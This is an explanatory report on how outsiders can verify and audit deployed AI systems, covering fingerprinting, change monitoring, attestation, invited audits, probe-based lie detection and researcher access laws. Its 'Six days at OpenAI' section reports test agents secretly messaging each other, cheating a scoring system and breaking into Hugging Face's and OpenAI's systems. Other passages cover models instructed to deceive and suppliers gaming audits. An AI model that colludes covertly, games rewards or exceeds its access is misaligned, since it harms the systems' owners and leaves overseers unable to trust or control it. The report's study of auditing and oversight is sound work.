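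GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure was 0.39 from GPT-4 from OpenAI, which is closer to the typical distance between different models than to the distance within a single model. An update or a difference in serving software could explain the gap, but it matters to the many public bodies that buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.14 from an openly available Qwen model. Bruckner does not accuse either company of fraud.

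The method works best through an API, because the tester needs to set a fixed system prompt that asks for one-word answers. Bruckner also excluded models whose hidden reasoning could not be switched off. An employee using a workplace assistant usually can't remove its system prompt, so a mismatch with the API might come from the prompt alone.

### Watching one system for changes

An organisation may care more about whether its assistant has changed since the last test than whether it matches the consumer app. The organisation can check this without the original weights by comparing the assistant's current answers with its earlier ones.

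Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which some APIs reveal, to check whether the model behind an API had changed. They sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and looked for lasting shifts in the probabilities for the first word of the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents per endpoint. In experiments on models they ran themselves, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

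In just over four months, researchers found 37 suspected changes to model endpoints. None occurred on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI, but two occurred on the four Azure endpoints. The method can't distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware or software. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

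Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, revealed these probabilities. A later paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that uses only the words of the reply. It looks for prompts where two words are almost tied as the most likely first word of the reply. With randomness turned down, even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so one of the words stops appearing. Each check sends five such prompts three times each, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One was confirmed by Together AI's public log, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one.

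Developers could use this kind of monitoring too. The same paper cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's responses in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

### Hardware attestation

Behavioural tests can only suggest which model is running, but attestation provides a signed technical record of it. Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip designed so that even the company operating the computer cannot read or alter it. Cai and colleagues describe how to run a language model inside one, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out the checks for a public agency. Together, they describe a four-step process.

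1. As the protected system starts, the hardware measures its software by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The measured software then calculates the hash of the model's weights.
2. The person checking the system sends it a fresh random number. The chip puts this number and the measurements into a report and signs it with a secret key that chains back to the chip's manufacturer.
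3. The checker confirms that the signature is valid, that the measurements match an approved list, and that the report contains the random number. The last check stops anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The checker connects to the model using an encryption key created inside the protected area, so that the provider can't redirect the questions to a different computer.

The weights can stay secret, because the file cannot be reconstructed from its hash. If a developer attested both its consumer and enterprise versions, matching hashes would show that both used the same weights. Versions that behave the same can still have different hashes, since even a harmless change to the file produces a new hash. The hash of the weights also does not cover the system prompt or the other layers of the deployed system.

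Bicakci proposes an AI system that helps score grant applications and produces a signed record linking each application to the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the resulting score. An appeal board could use the record to check that the agency used the approved model and rules and did not alter the score afterwards. The benefits office could keep similar records for claimants' letters. A claimant who appealed would then know which system had made a suggestion, although, as Bicakci acknowledges, the records would not show that the suggestion was fair.

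Protection can require little extra computing. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia graphics chip with and without it. Protection reduced the text produced per second by about 15% when the system handled one request at a time, and by less than 3% with 64 at once. The larger obstacle is that the provider has to set up the hardware, let outsiders inspect the software that runs the model, and agree to issue reports.

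The checker also has to trust the manufacturer. On Amazon's Nitro system, Amazon both operates the computer and vouches for it, so a customer who doubts Amazon gets less assurance than from a chip made by a separate company such as Intel or AMD. Researchers have found ways to attack protected areas, and manufacturers have to keep fixing the flaws.

### Tying an audit to the model in use

Attestation could also let customers check whether the model they are using is the one tested in a published audit, which they currently can't do. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that links the model in use to the audited one.

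The auditor sends encrypted test questions into a protected area of a computer, and the developer sends in the encrypted model, so neither sees the other's material. The computer runs the test and signs a record linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The record goes into a public log. When the developer offers the model to customers, the protected system checks the model's hash against the log and stops if it doesn't match. Each reply can come with a signed record of the model, its audit score, the question and the answer.

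The prototype worked but was slow and expensive, because Amazon's protected areas could not use graphics chips. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper's lower figure of 21.7 times compares an unprotected ordinary processor with a graphics chip, so it leaves out the cost of protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times, and measurements by Cai and colleagues suggest it could be much lower.

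Because of memory limits, the test also used a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. This copy scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the higher-precision version, though part of the gap came from other settings. The design allows a developer to audit a quantised copy and deploy the full model, with a signed record that one came from the other. The record would be accurate, but the audit would have been run on the quantised copy rather than the model customers used.

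The audit score would also cover only what the auditor had loaded. If a software company fine-tuned the audited model on a council's past decisions, the hash would change and the old score would no longer apply. If it only added a system prompt about fraud, the weights would still match the audit, even though the prompt might have made the assistant less fair. For the benefits assistant, the auditor would need to test and measure the model and prompt together.

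More recent work extends these records to systems with several models. *KNOX* (2026) proposes signing each model's output, so that a provider could not secretly replace the model that plans a task or the one that checks the result. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) linked an AI agent's recorded outcome to a signed report on the computer's state, but only with simulated security hardware. The paper leaves the use of real hardware and a measured model to future work.

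Customers can't yet buy an attested audit from the main suppliers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google do not sign their results. Ansari places signed evaluation results among technologies that need roughly five to ten more years of research. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because a small version already works, but suppliers have little reason to offer signed results until customers ask for them.

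### Who could check an enterprise system

| Check | Customer | Developer or hosting company | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare answers from two versions | Yes, with an account for each | Yes | Only with an account for each |
| Rank-based test | Only if it can run a genuine copy | Yes | Only with access to the system and a genuine copy |
| One-word fingerprint | Yes, through an API with a trusted reference | Yes | Public APIs only, unless the customer gives access |
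| Monitoring for changes | Yes, by comparing new answers with old ones | Yes | Public APIs only, unless the customer gives access |
| Attestation | Can check reports if the supplier issues them | Has to set it up | Can check reports if someone shares them |

The developer or hosting company can do the most to check whether two versions are the same model, but it has an interest in the result. It can look up which snapshot it is running, so its customers mainly need a way to confirm what it tells them. On a classified network, an inspector with clearance could compare the hash of the weights with that of the model the developer had tested, and publish only whether they matched. But the government would control the computers, and Ansari studied 20 mechanisms, including attestation, and rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that wants to cheat.

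The benefits office could start with a much simpler test. On the day it accepts the assistant, it could run 25 fictional letters through the assistant ten times each and keep the 250 answers. It could repeat this every month and compare the new answers with the originals, using both the MMD and the number of suggested fraud checks. If it treated a p-value below 0.05 on the MMD as an alarm, it should expect a false alarm about every 20 months. After an alarm, the software company could check whether it had changed the prompt, the filters or the guidance documents, then ask the cloud company about the snapshot.

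The university could analyse these answers without an account, and the letters would contain no claimant's private information. The university would still have to trust that the council had sent every answer and that the answers came from the assistant caseworkers use. It could use signed records to confirm which system produced each answer. It could also write the letters itself and expect exactly 250 answers back, which would make it harder for the council to leave out bad ones.

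## Audits by outsiders whom the developer lets in

Developers sometimes invite outsiders to examine a model. These auditors can get things that a university team usually can't, such as an unreleased snapshot, a copy with the safety filters switched off, or a desk in the developer's office. In return, the developer usually has a say in what they examine, how long they have and what they may publish.

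Most invited audits examine the developer's own models, often before release, so even a thorough audit may not cover the assistant that a council's caseworkers use.

### Testing before release

Developers and outside evaluators usually negotiate each contract individually and keep it confidential, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Some developers don't name the evaluators they used. Typically, the developer gives the evaluators access to an early snapshot of the model. The evaluators run their tests and write up the results, and the developer reviews the report before publication.

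Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, but some outsiders get much more. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving them early snapshots of models and some of the company's own test results. Groups that tested for cybersecurity and biological risks received models both with and without safety measures, so they could distinguish what a model can do from what its filters stop it doing. Several other groups could read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers.

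Evaluators often have little time. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had about a week to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5.

Evaluators also differ in whether the developer pays them. METR takes no fee from OpenAI for independent assessments but accepts free use of the API. Other evaluators sometimes get funding from the companies they assess. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's goodwill to be invited back.

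The developer may also see the test questions, and could train a model to do well on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that prevented this. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and expected this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. The university would want the same protection for its benefits letters, because a supplier that saw them in advance could prepare the assistant for them.

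Companies usually review the results before publication. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators of Anthropic's models may publish independently, but only after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody can take its findings out of context.

Government institutes work under similar limits. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before launch. It tested the model for signs of misalignment, such as attempts to preserve itself, and changed features of the test environment to see whether those features explained the results. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also examined a snapshot. The outside testers shared summaries with Anthropic, which tried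 to reproduce their findings. Anthropic, rather than the testers, then compared the snapshots with the final version that customers received.

Brundage and colleagues also mention pilots with the American government's institute, and say that some work with government institutes has included access to chain of thought and internal documents. The voluntary American pre-release review can last up to 30 days, longer than most of the outside testers above had. But neither that review nor the British institute's week of testing Claude would cover a council's guidance documents, because the council would not yet have connected them to the model.

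### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a proposal for audits that go much further than this. Independent experts would use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to compare the developers' practices with set standards. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits.

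The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states |
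| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, incident records, staff interviews | That the parts examined are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
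| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, inspections at short notice | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. It estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, if companies and funders invested enough.

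A developer may fine-tune a model for one customer, install the weights in another's data centre and give a government agency a version with different safeguards. An auditor could correctly conclude that the main product is safe but miss a riskier version that few people can see. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. They also warn of configuration drift, in which a new filter, tool or system prompt makes an audit out of date.

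At AAL-1, an auditor can rule out few of these errors. At AAL-2, the auditor uses statistical tests like those in the previous section to check that the model being examined is the one in use. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation. An AAL-3 auditor would have access to all the company's models, which should include any built for government, though examining a classified deployment would still require clearance.

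Even so, the audit examines the developer, so an AAL-4 audit could establish a great deal about the underlying model without testing how the benefits assistant treats claimants. The proposal's four areas of risk are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. Its examples are mostly large-scale harms and do not include unfair treatment of benefits applicants.

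Another difficulty is that an auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. The paper suggests disclosing financial ties, limiting how much an auditor earns from one client and creating a body to oversee auditors, like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that already do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in the demand for it as well as experience of its problems.

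They propose that the company's board see the full report and the public see a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. They also want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, particularly for health and defence. This could help customers more than a voluntary scheme, because a health service could refuse to buy a model unless the audit covered the version it would use. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission audits, according to MINT Research.

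### How much access an auditor needs

Across the four levels, greater confidence comes with greater access. An auditor with limited access might be able to compensate by asking more questions or analysing the answers better. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured when this works.

They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied three resources:

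- Access started with the model's answer alone. The next step added its raw score or the probabilities of its words, and further steps added its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its computation, beginning with the one nearest the output.
- Data meant the number of questions or conversations the probe could use.
- Compute meant the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

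The researchers ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

The first task was a fairness audit. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories, on artificial data. Each probe had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average for group A − average for group B|

A gap of 0 means equal treatment on this measure, and 1 is the largest possible gap. The probe could use 4 to 100 questions. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of questions. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because an auditor can measure the gap by collecting enough of the model's outputs.

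In the second task, the probe had to detect when a dishonest developer answered a question about one case with the model's answer to a similar case. The researchers measured the probability that the probe would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given only the classifier's final answer, the probe scored about 0.5 however much data or compute it had. On average, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Extra data helped up to about 100 questions per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

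The third task, lie detection, used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some system prompts told the model to answer truthfully and others told it to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The table gives average scores on the same scale as before. The first figure is an estimate based on the gain the paper reports.

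| Access | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer with 100 conversations gave a slightly better score than access to no hidden layers with 3,000. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035. However, results differed between models. With only the text of the replies, the score was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral, and for Mistral more data could make up for missing access.

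The lie detectors did not generalise well. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, in which a model changed its answer under pressure from a harmful request, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data often made results on other kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned to recognise the instruction to deceive.

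Apollo Research (2026) argues that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims without deeper access, including when governments buy AI for high-stakes work. The results on manipulation and lies partly support this. For lies, one layer provided most of the benefit, so a developer might help an auditor without handing over the weights. But an auditor who relied on a lie detector that had worked well in the laboratory could be badly misled by a new kind of lie.

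### What an auditor can learn by asking questions

An auditor who can only query an enterprise system can therefore test it well for unfairness, provided the contract allows enough queries. Suppose the benefits assistant suggests a fraud check for 12% of letters with foreign-sounding names and 10% of the others. With 100 independent letters in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100), or about 4.4 percentage points, so the auditor could not distinguish a 2-point gap from chance. With 2,500 in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points and the auditor would probably detect the gap. Using pairs of letters that differ only in the name could reduce the number needed. The supplier could make this audit useless by limiting the university to 100 letters, whereas keeping the model's weights secret would hardly hinder it.

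The auditor can conclude much less from the test if the supplier might cheat. A dishonest supplier could recognise the test letters and answer every one as though the name were British. The answers would look normal, and sending thousands more letters in the same way would not expose the cheating. The council could make cheating harder by having caseworkers submit the letters from their usual accounts, mixed in with ordinary work. The auditor could also compare the test results with the fraud checks the assistant suggested in real cases, though real claimants differ in more than their names.

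Lies are also a practical concern, because an assistant might tell a caseworker that it had read all of a claimant's evidence when it had opened only the first page. The council probably can't give an auditor access to the model's hidden layers, since the developer or cloud company controls them. But it may have logs that show which files the assistant opened, and checking these could be more reliable than using a lie detector. Goyal and colleagues did not include logs in their experiments, though they suggest that others could.

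The fairness and manipulation results come from small artificial classifiers with five inputs each, and nobody has shown that the same figures hold for a workplace assistant. Many of the published charts also show the best of 64 runs, which an auditor with one attempt might not match. The explanation for the fairness result is simple enough that it should apply to workplace assistants too, but the size of the benefit from each extra layer may not carry over.

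### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages in a software store that OpenAI ran for them, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, and they were looking for a way to cheat the scoring system.

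OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had seven agreed questions to answer. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free API credits.

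The outside researchers could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the model as well. The outside researchers could read what the agents had written and done, but could not change a detail and rerun the model to see whether it behaved differently.

OpenAI also had the right to redact anything that was not public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It let the researchers publish 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in their private report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check that, but they learn more from the statement than they would from an unexplained redaction.

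OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps in their drafts, it invited them back twice and provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The final set contained most of the relevant activity.

Many transcripts were so long that the researchers had to use AI agents to analyse them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

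While drafting the report on their work with OpenAI, METR's researchers worried that a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Any audit that depends on an invitation would face this pressure, even when the auditor takes no fee.

The review's biggest limit was its scope. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the narrower dates. The researchers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, how far the intruders got, or how well OpenAI responded.

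On those subjects, the public depends mainly on the company for information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and that an internal team noticed some of this late that month. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, and agents went on to break into more of OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The account is candid. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but METR and Redwood did not check the company's account.

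Customers could learn little from the inquiry about the versions they use. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public, but the test left out the cybersecurity filters that customers would have had. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. That figure is the most relevant one for customers, but it comes from OpenAI alone and may not hold for products built on the API.

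METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent, while Goyal and colleagues treat it as evidence that outside investigators still have no agreed level of authority. Both views seem fair, because the public learned far more about the agents' behaviour than it would have from OpenAI's account alone, but OpenAI decided which parts of the incident the outsiders could study.

### Evaluators inside the company

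Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for longer periods, could avoid some of these problems. They could follow a model through training and see changes that a week of testing would miss. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small number of embedded evaluators, who have a lot of access, with a larger group of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and an October Reuters report on a dispute about how much independent reviews should make public.

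Choosing a consulting firm raises a question about independence. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should keep audit work strictly separate from consulting, since a firm that hopes to sell other services has a reason not to upset its client. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

An embedded evaluator could also examine the enterprise and government versions, if the agreement allowed it. But where a cloud company does not share customers' prompts with the developer, an evaluator at Anthropic could do little to check what the benefits assistant had told a caseworker.

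### Auditing the finished system

Other industries have long audited how the parts of a system work together. In aviation, independent auditors follow a set standard and test the whole system for system-level faults. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for similar audits of AI. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that focused on the connections between parts.

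The review distinguishes three places where an auditor can look for problems. In the benefits office, the first is inside the assistant, where retrieval software might pass the model the wrong guidance note. The second is between the assistant and its users, because caseworkers might accept its suggestions without reading the letter. The third is between companies' systems, where a developer's update to a model might change how the software company's product behaves.

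Davis and colleagues report that nearly 75% of the audits took an internal approach, which they attribute to a lack of access to data, models and ways of getting problems fixed. They may have reached this figure simply by subtracting the 25.9% of documents that give outside suppliers a role, so it is a rough guide to how many audits lacked an independent auditor. Other results also suggest that many lacked one. Fewer than half the documents used the word "auditor" to describe anyone's role, and about two-thirds shared responsibility among several roles, such as developers, medical experts and users. It was often unclear who would be accountable for the conclusion.

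Sharing the work can still be useful. One study of an AI tool for reading medical scans proposed that a radiologist and a data scientist together review every case the AI had got wrong. The radiologist could judge whether a mistake would harm a patient, and the data scientist could look for its cause. A hospital could do this with a tool it uses, even if the developer refused to open the model. But if both people worked for the hospital, patients would have to trust it to report the bad results.

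Researchers who audited Pymetrics, a hiring platform, examined only one of its products because they couldn't get access to the others. An audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca found that relying on outside suppliers for models and data limited what both the company and its auditors could examine.

These audits test something closer to the version people use than pre-release testing does, but the field is young. Around two-thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Only 5.2% concerned public services, compared with 34.5% for healthcare. Some documents presented as audits of a system covered only the model's accuracy. The search ended in November 2024, so it missed any later audits of the workplace assistants that councils and hospitals have since bought.

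The benefits office could commission an audit of this kind itself. It could let the university choose several thousand letters and send them through the assistant, while the software company showed the university its system prompt in confidence. The council could check the draft report for personal information and factual errors but would have no power to remove an embarrassing result. The council would need the software company's agreement to publish. Ideally someone else would pay for the audit, because the council would have its own reasons to want a favourable report.

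## Legal protection and access rights for independent researchers

The investigators OpenAI invited could study only what the company had agreed to show them. Outsiders would not need an invitation if developers promised in advance not to punish good-faith research, if the law gave researchers a right to data, or if the organisation using an AI system let them test it.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans and legal action. Many software companies already make such promises to people who look for security flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending these promises to research on any content that a developer's rules forbid users to produce, such as hate speech or misinformation.

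Under the legal part of the proposal, a developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under American laws against hacking and breaking digital locks, and would waive any terms of use that prohibited their work. Under the technical part, the developer would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would reinstate any suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and stop testing if they came across other people's data.

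Attackers could pose as researchers to gain these protections. Longpre and colleagues reply that legal protection would depend on what people did, so someone who misused a model could not claim it afterwards. Protection from account bans is harder to provide, because a developer has to decide quickly whether a suspicious user is dangerous. The paper suggests letting universities and non-profits approve researchers and give them access keys, with each organisation responsible for any misuse of its keys. A developer unwilling to share decisions about access could at least offer a transparent appeal. Neither protection would cover criminal charges, which matters for tests that might produce illegal images.

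Longpre and colleagues also reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its policy to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though the policy's scope was still unclear. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process for users they had penalised.

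The reviewers knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing work, and the lost subscriptions can cost hundreds of dollars. The paper withholds most of the other cases to protect the researchers' identities. Its evidence comes partly from conversations among colleagues, so it shows that suspensions happen but not how often.

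A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. This policy brief summarises the 2024 review and shares several of its authors, so it does not independently confirm that review's findings. Davidson and colleagues read five developers' terms in November 2025, and these still appeared to bar research into bypassing safeguards.

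Organisations that want to protect researchers can adopt standard wording from HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws. An organisation that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and exempts that research from conflicting terms of use. The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls, so it cannot authorise research on anyone else's AI.

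With that limit, if the software company behind the benefits assistant adopted the statement, the university would be safe from that company but not necessarily from the developer or the cloud company. The definition of good-faith research could also be a problem, because it requires researchers to use their findings primarily to make the system, or the people who use it, safer. Caseworkers use the assistant, but a biased suggestion would harm claimants. A sensible company would probably not rely on that distinction, but a cautious university lawyer might want the wording changed.

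Even an ideal safe harbour would mainly help with products that researchers can already access, as would the research addendum that Davidson and colleagues proposed. For a closed enterprise system, a safe harbour would mostly help people who already have access. A bank's own security team, for example, could test a coding tool with less fear of losing the service.

### A legal right to data

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further by requiring some companies to give researchers data. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which include illegal content, harm to mental health and threats to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

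For publicly accessible data, researchers apply directly to the company under Article 40(12). They can work for a non-profit organisation instead of a university. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what the research needs.

Article 40(4) covers internal data and has stricter conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge. They apply to the Digital Services Coordinator (the national authority that supervises online services) in either their own country or the country where the company has its EU base. The coordinator in the company's country decides, normally within 80 working days. If it approves, it sends the company a formal request that specifies the data and how the researchers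 will access it. For sensitive data, it can require researchers to work inside a secure computer system and take no copies.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the rules for this process and gives examples of what researchers can request. These include records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions of a feature. A company can ask the coordinator to change a request, for instance because the data does not exist. Commercial concerns may justify stricter confidentiality but are not automatic grounds for refusal.

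Researchers have struggled to use this right. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process, so the team was better prepared than most. In February 2026, the Irish coordinator rejected the application on five of seven criteria, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The coordinator found, among other things, that the team had not sufficiently proved it could keep the data secure, which is a reasonable requirement for access to data about people's online activity. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight applications that the national coordinator received by the end of 2025.

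Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) that none had yet led to access. In September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported from a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that coordinators still had not approved any. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller found these superficial, so researchers have to guess what a company holds before they can ask for it.

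### Does the data match what users see?

More researchers have used the public-data route, often through research interfaces that the companies built. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, checked whether the interfaces of Meta and TikTok supplied what ordinary users had seen. They set up two automated accounts that behaved like people interested in politics. One scrolled through Instagram, which Meta owns, before the 2024 American presidential election, and the other scrolled through TikTok before the 2025 German election. Their software recorded more than 4,000 posts as they appeared, and the researchers then looked for the same posts through the research interfaces.

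One study reports that researchers could get about 75% of the posts from TikTok and 50% from Instagram. For those posts, TikTok's interface provided 17% of the data fields that an ordinary web browser receives, and Instagram's provided 42%. The missing fields seem to include fact-checking notes and limits on sharing, though the researchers had to infer this from the fields' names.

The Instagram figure is out of date. It reflects an old rule that gave researchers full data only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49.35% of the posts. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude only 2.47%. The figures for data fields are also less reliable than they look, because TikTok's comes from another team's comparison in July 2023 and Instagram's comes from a single post.

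The TikTok result points to a more lasting problem, the loss of posts before researchers can collect them. By 4 March 2025, about 23% of the posts the TikTok account had seen were no longer available, usually because someone had deleted them or made them private. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. A researcher who started collecting data a few weeks late would have missed much of the material that mattered most to a study of the election. The interfaces also left out live broadcasts and temporary posts.

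Query limits make such gaps difficult to fill. Meta allowed 1,000 queries a week, and each automated account scrolled through 200 to 300 posts a day in about an hour. At one query per post, a week's allowance would cover three to five days of one account's feed.

Bekavac and Mayer want the law to let researchers collect public data themselves, partly to check the data companies supply. The Commission moved in this direction in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision confirms that platforms cannot use their contracts to ban scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages. Developers can decline to offer researchers a safe harbour without facing a comparable penalty.

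### ChatGPT under the DSA

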